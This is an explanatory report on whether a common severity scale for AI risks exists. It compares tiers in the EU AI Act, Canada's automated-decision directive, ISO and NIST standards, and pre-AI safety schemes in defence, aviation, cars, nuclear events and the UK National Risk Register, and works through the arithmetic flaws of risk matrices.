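# Is There a Common Scale for the Severity of AI Risks? Tiers in Regulation, Standards and Company Frameworks

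## What a severity tier is and what would count as a common standard

A severity tier is one step on an ordered scale of harm, for example "more than 1,000 deaths". Safety engineers sorted accidents into such tiers long before anyone regulated artificial intelligence. Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies now do something similar for AI, with labels such as "high", "critical" and "catastrophic". The same label can refer to different kinds of things, as when a company calls a model's abilities "critical" and an engineer calls a brake failure "critical".

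Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) called the approaches then in use "divergent and sometimes incompatible" in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They granted that the variety had left room for experiment, but thought it made companies' practices hard to compare and the total risk society accepts from them hard to work out. Whether a common scale has emerged depends both on the schemes and on what we mean by "severity" and "common".

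### Severity, likelihood and acceptance

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period or number of uses. A risk level combines the two. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, treats severity and probability as separate elements of risk. It breaks probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

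A small example shows why the separation matters. Suppose that a drug-dosing program has, each year, a 1 in 10 chance of a fault that kills 10 people. Suppose that another program has, each year, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 1,000,000. Expected deaths are probability times deaths:

- dosing fault: 0.1 × 10 = 1 expected death a year
- epidemic: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 expected death a year

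The two risks are on the same step of a scale of expected deaths but far apart on a scale of severity, because the epidemic kills 100,000 times as many people. Over twenty years, the dosing fault has about an 88% chance of happening at least once and the epidemic about a 1 in 50,000 chance, so a regulator who waits for incidents will learn a good deal about dosing programs and almost nothing about epidemics.

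A safeguard such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests makes the epidemic less likely but no less deadly. This lowers the risk level without changing the severity tier. Caputo and colleagues define their "risk tiers" by expected harm, so under their definition the filter could move the whole system down a tier.

An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a risk may be taken. One example is "no more than one expected death a year", which both programs pass. If the rule also requires "no more than a 1 in 10,000,000 yearly chance of over 100,000 deaths", the dosing program still passes but the other fails. Arithmetic can't show which rule is better. ISO/IEC ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society" and uses "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Caputo and colleagues give an example of a criterion based on both the probability and the severity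 of harm. An 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable but a 95% chance unacceptable, while for serious harm a 1% chance might be acceptable but a 5% chance unacceptable. They write that who sets such levels is an important political question, which governments were leaving to the companies in mid-2025.

### Ordered scales and measured quantities

Deaths can be counted, so they can be added or averaged, and two hundred deaths are twice as many as one hundred. The steps of an ordered scale don't support this arithmetic because they only rank harms by how bad they are, without specifying how much worse one step is than another.

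Suppose a scale defines level 1 as fewer than 10 deaths, level 2 as 10 to 99, level 3 as 100 to 999, and level 4 as 1,000 or more. Any level 4 event then kills more than ten times as many people as any level 2 event, not twice as many, and the ratio has no upper limit because level 4 has no ceiling.

This would be a pedantic point if people did not do arithmetic with the level numbers, but they do. Some risk matrices (grids with severity along one side and likelihood along the other) multiply the two levels into a score. Let likelihood level 1 mean a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, level 2 a chance from there up to 1 in 100, level 3 up to 1 in 10, and level 4 anything higher. Now compare two risks:

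| Deaths if it happens | Yearly chance | Severity × likelihood | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 in 50 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.4 |

The smaller risk gets the higher score even though every rating in the table is correct. The error comes from treating the labels "4" and "2" as amounts.

Ordered scales remain useful where no good unit exists. The risk lexicon of the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) describes a scheme from product-safety law with four severity categories, ranging from harm that first aid can treat to lasting illness or death. The categories depend on factors such as whether the injured person can recover. They are guidance only, and assessors should change the category when the case calls for it. For AI harms that are hard to quantify, Caputo and colleagues suggest building tiers from scenarios, with a fully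 realised harmful scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as the lower ones. These tiers have an order but no unit, so organisations that start from different scenarios will have trouble comparing their top tiers.

### Four things called "tiers"

People who work on AI governance use "tier", "level" and similar words for at least four kinds of rating.

Severity tiers rate harms, as the four product-safety categories do. Use classes rate applications. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that software that screens job applicants is "high-risk" under the EU AI Act because employment is one of the sensitive areas the Act lists. Capability thresholds rate models. A company might set one at the point where its model gives people much more help in making a dangerous biological agent than an internet search would. Incident grades rate events that have already happened.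 Under the AI Act, for example, an AI malfunction that leads to someone's death is a "serious incident".

One rating does not determine the others. The screening software is high-risk in law even though its errors may deprive people of jobs without ever killing anyone. A model may cross a capability threshold but stay on a company's servers and harm no one. An ordinary chatbot that is lightly regulated as an application may run on a model whose abilities worry its developer.

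The categories also overlap in practice. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, each provider should define measurable risk tiers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may base them on a model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, estimates of risk or other metrics. So two providers following the code could give the same name to tiers that measure different things.

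### Risk and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The wording follows the definition in ISO/IEC's guide almost exactly. Neither text prescribes a formula for combining the two, so one could calculate expected deaths or use a matrix.

The same article defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can do many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems and applications. Large language models like those behind popular chatbots are the obvious example. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

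Systemic risk takes a little more unpacking. A risk counts as systemic if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models on record.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so widely or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
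- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer of a model to the companies that build on it and their customers.

The definition specifies no number of deaths or sum of money. It separates systemic risks from other risks but does not rank them by severity. Severity alone does not make a risk systemic, because a grave danger that small, old models pose as much as the newest ones is hard to call specific to high-impact capabilities. Those capabilities are defined by comparison with the best models, so the level required rises as the best models improve.

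The law therefore rates two different things. It regulates AI systems based on risk and general-purpose models based on capability, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

### Who writes standards, and what force they have

*Published Standards*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, defines a standard as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Under world trade rules, standards are voluntary and technical regulations are mandatory. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains this distinction because people often confuse the two.

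The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have national standards bodies from around the world as members. A guide such as *Safety aspects* needs the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. ISO and IEC cannot compel companies to follow what they publish, and BSI's *Risk management* (2022), the British edition of ISO's risk vocabulary, states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

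CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, and some of their documents have legal effect. At the European Commission's request, they and the telecommunications body ETSI write harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the Commission publishes the reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirement in question (a "presumption of conformity"). The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports the first such standard for the AI Act. It covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI.

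CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion standard on risk management, went out to national members for comment as a draft in May 2026. According to the scope statement in *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two providers could therefore both comply while accepting different levels of risk.

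The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance.

These bodies do not share one definition of "risk". ISO's general vocabulary defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the safety definition, which is based on harm, and gives the safety definition priority for the most capable AI systems. Under the ISO definition, a company that rates threats to its own objectives could rank a lawsuit above an injury to a stranger.

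### Five tests for a common standard

Agreement comes in degrees, and a shared word such as "critical" is the cheapest degree of it. Five tests ask for more.

1. The same object. The schemes must rate the same kind of thing, whether harms, applications, models or past events. A scale of harms and a scale of model abilities cannot agree on a boundary, any more than a speed limit can agree with a weight limit.
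2. The same units. Deaths, money lost and a novice's rate of success at a laboratory task are all possible units. Schemes with different units could still pass if their authors agreed on a conversion, such as a sum of money that counts as equal to one death.
3. The same boundaries. If one scheme starts "catastrophic" at 100 deaths and another at 10,000, they share a label and no tier. The boundary includes the small print: whether deaths must come from a single event, over what period likelihood runs, and whether the scheme counts all of the harm or only the part that the model adds to what people could already do without it.
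4. The same consequence. Reaching the tier must lead to the same response, for example a report to a regulator, a set of safeguards or a halt to development.
5. Adoption by bodies with authority. A legislature or a regulator with powers of enforcement has the most. A harmonised standard comes next, then a voluntary standard from ISO or guidance from NIST, and last a policy that a company writes for itself and can rewrite.

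The first three tests build on one another, since nobody can compare boundaries without comparable units, or units without a common object. The fourth is more independent. Two companies could both promise to halt at "critical" and mean different things by it. Two governments could also share a scale, including its boundaries, and want different responses, much as countries that all measure temperature in Celsius set different limits for heat at work. Caputo and colleagues think the number of tiers and the cut-offs between them should depend on how much risk a society will tolerate, so some failures on the third and fourth tests might reflect differences in values rather than a lack of coordination.

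There is also a case against adopting a common standard too early. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing standards for AI risk predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones, and that the science has not settled. A boundary that everyone adopts now could prove to be in the wrong place. *Risk Tiers* replies that even an imperfect scheme could prevent serious harm and would show where research is missing.

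None of the tests requires unanimity. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". One dissenting firm would hardly matter in a large industry, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each could plausibly claim to be an important part.

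## Severity scales in safety engineering and public risk management before AI

Several industries have severity scales that would pass most of the five tests, at least among their own members. Engineers and officials developed these scales in different ways. None of the scales below distinguishes a thousand deaths from a million.

### Weapons, aircraft and cars

The US Department of Defense sorts accidents involving military equipment into four severity categories. Each accident goes in the highest category that any of its effects reaches.

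| Category | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

The severity table in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* covers environmental damage as well as deaths and financial losses. The standard's foreword mentions an increase in the dollar values. In the previous edition the top category began at $1 million, so a $5 million loss was catastrophic. It is now critical, while a single death remains catastrophic.

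Engineers then pair the severity category with a probability level, from "frequent" to "improbable", and use a grid to convert the pair into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. This level determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one goes to a top acquisition official. A programme needs formal approval to use other definitions. According to ANSI's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the standard's definitions and core requirements are mandatory once a customer requires the standard in a contract.

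Civil aviation ties severity to probability more tightly. For each way that a system on a large aeroplane can fail, the manufacturer classifies the effect and then has to show that the failure is rare enough. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, covers this classification and the calculation of an average probability per flight hour. The limits are:

- major failure, which makes it significantly harder for the crew to cope and may injure people: 1 in 100,000
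- hazardous failure, which may kill or seriously injure a few of those on board: 1 in 10 million
- catastrophic failure, which kills several people or more, usually with the loss of the aircraft: 1 in 1 billion

The regulations express these probabilities in words. In the European version, as summarised by the training company Sassofia (2024), an "extremely remote" failure may happen a few times in the lives of all aircraft of a type, and an "extremely improbable" one should never happen to any of them. The numbers are "aids to engineering judgment" and fit the words quite well. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 90,000 hours in their lives, the fleet flies 90 million hours, and the limits allow an average of 9 occurrences of a given hazardous failure and 0.09 of a given catastrophic one.

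Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from accident records. Aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The figure of 100 was a guess, and they admitted that it was arbitrary.

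Car makers use a different method under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. They rate each hazard three times:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive, or death)
- exposure, from E0 (too unlikely to consider) to E4 (a driving situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time)
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten drivers could avoid the harm)

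The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. If none of them is zero, a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management. A fault that locks the steering at motorway speed might be rated S3, E4 and C3. The sum is 10, so the developers must meet the strictest requirements for design and testing. If the same fault could occur only in a situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time (E2), the sum would be 8 and the level B, although the crash would be just as deadly. An ASIL therefore grades the care required, not the severity of the harm. The severity scale itself stops at S3, so a crash that kills one person gets the same severity rating as one that kills a coachload of people.

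### Nuclear events and nuclear limits

In 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to design a scale for telling the public how serious a nuclear event was. Accidents in the 1980s had attracted worldwide media attention, and France and Japan already had scales that the experts could draw on. The new scale, INES, has seven levels, plus a level 0 for events with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are called "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 "accidents".

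The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes a scale designed so that severity rises about tenfold with each level. A single death from radiation is level 4, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is level 5 and the 1986 Chernobyl accident is level 7.

National officials rate each event in three areas and use the highest rating. For effects on people and the environment, the accident levels depend on how much radioactivity escaped. Officials convert every substance released into the equivalent amount of iodine-131: tens to hundreds of terabecquerels for level 4, hundreds to thousands for level 5, thousands to tens of thousands for level 6, and more than that for level 7. The IAEA calls the choice of iodine "somewhat arbitrary", but it gives different releases a common unit. Using the doses people received instead would make a severe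 accident look mild if the authorities evacuated everyone in time.

The other two areas are damage to barriers inside a plant and failures of safety measures that caused no harm. Such near misses can reach level 3 at most. A level 3 rating alone therefore doesn't distinguish an actual overexposure from a near miss.

The top level has no upper limit. Japan raised its rating of the 2011 Fukushima accident from level 4 to level 5 and then to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, although its authorities estimated that Fukushima released about a tenth as much radioactive material. If the scale continued above level 7 in the same tenfold steps, the two accidents could be a level apart.

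Almost 80 countries have appointed national officers for INES. Governments could agree on the scale partly because a rating has so few consequences. Use of the scale is voluntary, and the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against using it to trigger an emergency response or to compare the safety of countries. INES also excludes military applications and malicious acts, so it does not cover the deliberate use of a stolen radioactive source to harm people.

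Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, developed limits on acceptable risk for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended the approach to other industries. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. A yearly risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

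These limits fix the severity at one person's death and vary the probability. They give the same result whether 10,000 neighbours each face a separate yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 or all face a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of one explosion that kills them all. Both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. HSE therefore added a criterion for large accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), under which the yearly probability of a single accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000.

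### The UK National Risk Register

The British government also rates nearly everything else that could go badly wrong in the country, from pandemics to plant pests. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these examples of what the five impact levels mean:

| Impact level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2. Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
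| 3. Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4. Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(The casualty ranges overlap in the original.) The July 2026 edition seems to use the same boundaries, at least in the middle of the scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register's "moderate" rating for an attack on data centres means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

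The boundaries for deaths rise fivefold at each step and those for money rise tenfold, so the implied value per death doubles at every boundary. Level 2 starts just above 8 deaths or at £10 million, about £1.25 million per death. Level 5 starts just above 1,000 deaths or at £10 billion, about £10 million per death. These ratios are not an official price of a life, because the figures are only examples and officials score impact on seven dimensions, including essential services, security and the environment. But anyone who puts deaths and money on a common scale sets an exchange rate between them, even if unintentionally.

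The method for combining the dimensions matters as much as the boundaries. In 2015 the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* took the mean of five scores, each from 0 to 5. An event with the top score for deaths and zero for everything else would have scored 1 overall. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences, so the same event should now score at or near the top.

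Likelihood also has five levels, from below 0.2% to above 25%. These are probabilities over two years for malicious risks and over five years for others, because malicious threats change faster. A 5% likelihood is therefore about 2.5% a year for a terrorist attack and 1% a year for a flood.

Each rating applies to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely ones. This keeps planning realistic but leaves extreme cases unrated. The top level still covers a very wide range. In 2026, a pandemic that makes up to half of the population ill and a failure of the water supply both have an impact rating of 5.

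The government classes artificial intelligence as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and gives it no impact level of its own. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method because the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. Officials must still consider how AI could worsen the acute risks in the register, such as cyber attacks. A cyber attack on a hospital would therefore have a place on the scale whether or not the attackers used AI.

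### Standards that leave the scale to the user

General risk standards apply to far more organisations than any of these schemes but specify much less. ISO 31000, the best-known guideline on risk management, contains no severity levels. Under it, each organisation should decide how to measure consequences and likelihood and how much risk to take. A bank and a chemical plant can therefore both follow it while setting entirely different boundaries between severity levels. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, builds on ISO 31000.

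IEC 31010, its companion on assessment techniques, describes how to construct a matrix and gives part of a consequence scale as an example. But users choose the number of levels and define them to suit their own situation.

ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, is stricter about procedure. Manufacturers must set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the severity and probability of each harm, and keep records of this work. They choose their own severity and probability levels, though a separate guidance document, ISO/TR 24971, suggests a five-step severity scale from "negligible" (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (the patient's death).

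NIST SP 800-30, US guidance on risks to information systems, comes closest to a ready-made scale. Its tables have five levels of impact, from "very low" to "very high", with matching scores out of 100. A "high" impact is a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation, individuals or the country, which may include loss of life, and a "very high" impact is multiple such effects. The scores have no unit such as deaths or dollars, and NIST presents the tables as examples that organisations can adapt.

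"Catastrophic" means the death of one patient in the medical guidance and more than 1,000 deaths in the British register. In the NIST tables, the word is part of the description of a merely "high" impact. The general standards leave the term undefined because they could not sensibly give the same loss the same rating for every organization. A loss of $10 million would ruin a small firm but barely affect a large bank.

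### What risk matrices get wrong

Many of these schemes end with a risk matrix. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. This can happen even when people read the label from the matrix without multiplying the level numbers.

The US military matrix provides an example. The standard's appendix suggests that "remote" could mean a probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000 but less than 1 in 1,000 over the life of an item. Take two remote risks:

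| Loss | Probability | Severity category | Risk on the grid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2 in 1,000,000 | Catastrophic | Serious | $20 |
| $9 million | 9 in 10,000 | Critical | Medium | $8,100 |

The second risk is about 400 times as large, yet the first gets the higher rating and needs a more senior signature. An organisation may reasonably fear large losses more than their average cost suggests. That can justify treating a death very differently from a bruise, but $10 million and $9 million are too close for it to justify the difference in ratings here.

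Cox's more worrying result is that a risk grid can set priorities worse than chance when more severe risks are less likely. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and a grid divides each in the middle. A risk in the lower half on both counts as "low", and a risk in the upper half on just one counts as "medium". Suppose also that every risk's probability equals 0.75 minus its severity. A risk with 0.375 on both is "low" and has an expected harm (probability times severity) of about 0.14, while a risk with severity 0.65 and probability 0.1 is "medium" and has an expected harm of 0.065. Every "medium" risk in this example has a smaller expected harm than every "low" one, so a manager who used the grid to set priorities would put the smaller expected harms first.

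A better-designed scale avoids much of this problem. In the middle of the National Risk Register's scale, each step multiplies both deaths and likelihood by about five. If someone ranks risks by adding the two level numbers, 40 deaths at a 4.9% likelihood scores 2 + 3 = 5, with about 2 expected deaths, while 201 deaths at 0.2% scores 4 + 2 = 6, with about 0.4. The order is still wrong, but a risk that scores one point higher can never have expected deaths more than about five times lower, and a risk that scores two points higher always has more expected deaths. The error in the military example is so large because one probability level covers a thousandfold range.

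This guarantee does not hold within the top severity level. An event with a 4% likelihood of killing 2,000 people scores 5 + 3 = 8, while one with a 0.9% likelihood of killing 2,000,000 scores 5 + 2 = 7. The second event scores lower, although its expected deaths are 18,000 and the first event's are 80.

People who use matrices have other arguments for them. IEC 31010 lists ease of use and quick ranking among their strengths, though it also lists several limitations, such as the difficulty of defining levels unambiguously. A matrix also makes people state severity and likelihood separately, and everyone can see which box they chose. Cox's comparisons assume that the true numbers are known, but if an expert can only place a probability somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, an expected loss of $8,100 is false precision. The British register draws lines around each point to show how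 uncertain the rating is. These arguments justify using a matrix to sort risks roughly when data are poor, but not to choose between two catastrophes that share an open-ended top level.

### Why these sectors could agree

Aviation had several advantages. An aircraft type has a known design and use, and everyone can count flight hours. Regulators derived their limit from past accidents and could refuse to approve a design that missed it. Manufacturers who wanted to sell the same aircraft in America and Europe also had reason to favour matching rules.

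The other cases suggest that a sector can do without some of these conditions. No single regulator covers all the world's car makers, but a supplier that sells braking systems to ten of them would rather use one set of grades than ten. INES had few severe accidents to draw on, and no authority could impose it on governments. But it covered one kind of hazard, which could be measured in a physical unit, and taking part placed little burden on governments. The National Risk Register does not cover a bounded product, but one government owns the whole list and needs to decide what to prepare for.

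Bounded products, regulators and injury records do not always lead to a common scale. Medical devices have all three, but ISO 14971 still leaves the severity levels to the manufacturer. Devices range from sticking plasters to heart valves, and a risk that would be unacceptable in a plaster may be worth taking in a valve that keeps someone alive. Makers of general-purpose AI models have a similar problem, since the same model may write birthday poems and help with chemistry.

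Aviation's way around missing data is also unavailable for general-purpose AI models. By a standard statistical rule, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour. They instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts. A general-purpose model has no parts with known failure rates, and even the equivalent of a flight hour is unclear. It could be a conversation, a user or a year on the market.

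## The first AI laws and standards, 2018 to 2024, and their revisions since

The first AI rules sorted systems mainly by use, which avoided the need for scarce data on failure rates. An official can tell that a program screens job applicants without knowing how often it fails. Standards bodies instead told organisations to devise their own scales and rate the severity of harms themselves.

### Five levels in Germany, four in Canada

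The German government set up a Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 to advise it on algorithms, AI and data, according to BfDI, the country's data protection authority. The 16 members delivered 75 recommendations in October 2019, as AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind* reports. For algorithmic systems, the Data Ethics Commission (2019) proposed five levels of "criticality":

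1. no or negligible potential for harm: no special rules
2. some potential for harm: duties such as transparency and a published risk assessment
3. regular or significant potential for harm: possibly also official approval before launch
4. serious potential for harm: continuous supervision as well, for example through a live data feed to the authorities
5. unacceptable potential for harm: a full or partial ban

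The commission based "potential for harm" on both likelihood and severity, so its levels rank risk rather than severity alone. It gave no probabilities or numbers of victims to separate the levels, so two officials could disagree about whether the same credit-scoring program's potential for harm was "significant" or "serious". Germany did not enact the scheme, but Fortune (2019) reported that the commission wanted EU-wide rules based on its proposals, and the EU's later Act has a similar outline.

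Canada already had binding rules by then. Its directive on automated decisions took effect in April 2019 and covers software that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions about people. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, lists the employment and transport departments and the federal police among the bodies that have assessed systems under it. Before launch, a department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the typical effects at each level, and the questionnaire supplies the scores:

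| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% |

The score determines the level, and reversibility and duration only contribute to the score. A decision with irreversible effects therefore does not automatically belong at Level IV, though the third column can be read that way. An older guidance page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat encouraged this reading by describing reversibility and duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels.

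The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Twenty of these, including the ones about reversibility and duration, cover impact and are worth 52 points in total. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, are worth 55. The remaining 62 points come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

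A system with the worst possible answers on impact and zero on everything else would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. One with zero on impact and the maximum on everything else would score 69%, which is Level III. Real systems are rarely this extreme, because a department that makes serious decisions about people usually holds sensitive data about them too. Still, the "impact level" partly measures how complicated a project is and how much data it needs.

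Two scoring rules make the level an even less direct measure of severity. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for precautions, such as audit trails and consultation, deducts 15% from its risk score. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so one that has never looked into how long the effects of its decisions last could get a lower level than one that has.

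The levels do have clear consequences. In 2024, the directive allowed software to decide cases on its own at Levels I and II but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

### Four classes in the EU

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 with "unacceptable", "high" and "limited" risks. The final text of July 2024 produces four classes:

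- prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring
- high-risk systems, which must meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and more
- systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine
- everything else, which the Act leaves largely unregulated

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may fall within one of eight sensitive areas, which Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

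Severity does play some part. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component, even if its maker describes it as a way to save energy, because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. A smart-home device whose failure would only make the house cold generally falls outside the class. Systems in the sensitive areas are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do a narrow clerical task, but systems that profile people are never exempt.

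Severity matters most when lawmakers draw up the list. The Commission may add new uses, and the Act requires it to consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily it could be reversed. These criteria could form a severity scale, but the Commission applies them to a whole category of uses, and only to decide whether to add it to the list.

The classes have changed less than the dates when their rules apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026. It added some prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for products. The European Parliament attributes the delay partly to missing standards.

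### One hiring tool under both schemes

A Canadian federal department and a European supermarket chain might buy the same program to read job applications and rank candidates. The Canadian directive would cover the department's use of it because hiring someone for the public service is an administrative decision, and the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives it as an example. The directive would not apply to a Canadian supermarket.

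The department answers the questionnaire and scores 90 points out of 169, or 53%. That is Level III, so a human must choose whom to hire. If the department also documents its precautions thoroughly, it could earn 62 of the 77 points for them, just over 80%. It would then deduct 15% from its 90 points, leaving 76.5, or 45%. The system would drop to Level II, and under the 2024 rules the program could make the decision alone, even though the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant would be the same.

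The European chain's program is high-risk because its supplier intends it for selecting job applicants, and the chain has no score to calculate. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and human involvement doesn't change its class. Good precautions don't lower the class either, since a high-risk system must have them anyway.

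Changing the program's purpose does change its class. If it also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, that use would be prohibited. A chatbot that only answered applicants' questions about opening hours would be subject to transparency requirements, and a spelling checker for job advertisements would be subject to almost no requirements.

The EU class does not measure how much harm a particular system could do. A family bakery that uses AI to rank twelve job applicants a year and a supermarket chain that uses it to rank 200,000 both have a high-risk system. So does a company whose software controls lift doors, where a failure could crush someone. Share trading is not on the list of sensitive areas, although the failure of a trading program could cost billions of pounds, enough for level 4 on the money scale in Britain's National Risk Register. Financial regulators have their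 own rules for such programs, which is a good reason to leave them off the list, but it means that the list reflects gaps in other laws as well as the size of possible harms.

Use classes are still useful because a supplier can find out which class its system falls into before anyone has measured an error rate, and the answer rarely depends on guesses about probability. The EU classes also do well on two of the five tests for a common standard, since each class brings the same duties throughout the EU and a legislature backs them. But they cannot provide boundaries between severity tiers because they do not rate individual harms.

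### One line for general-purpose models

Sorting by use does not work for a model that has no particular use. The Parliament and the member states' governments therefore added a separate chapter on general-purpose models while they negotiated the Act. The chapter divides these models into two groups, those with systemic risk and the rest.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A set of 3,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach that threshold in about 96 days.

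The provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the model stays in the class, the provider's duties include testing it for systemic risks and reducing them. The Act has no further tiers above the threshold, so a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations has the same duties as one that used 5 × 10^26, about 45 times as many.

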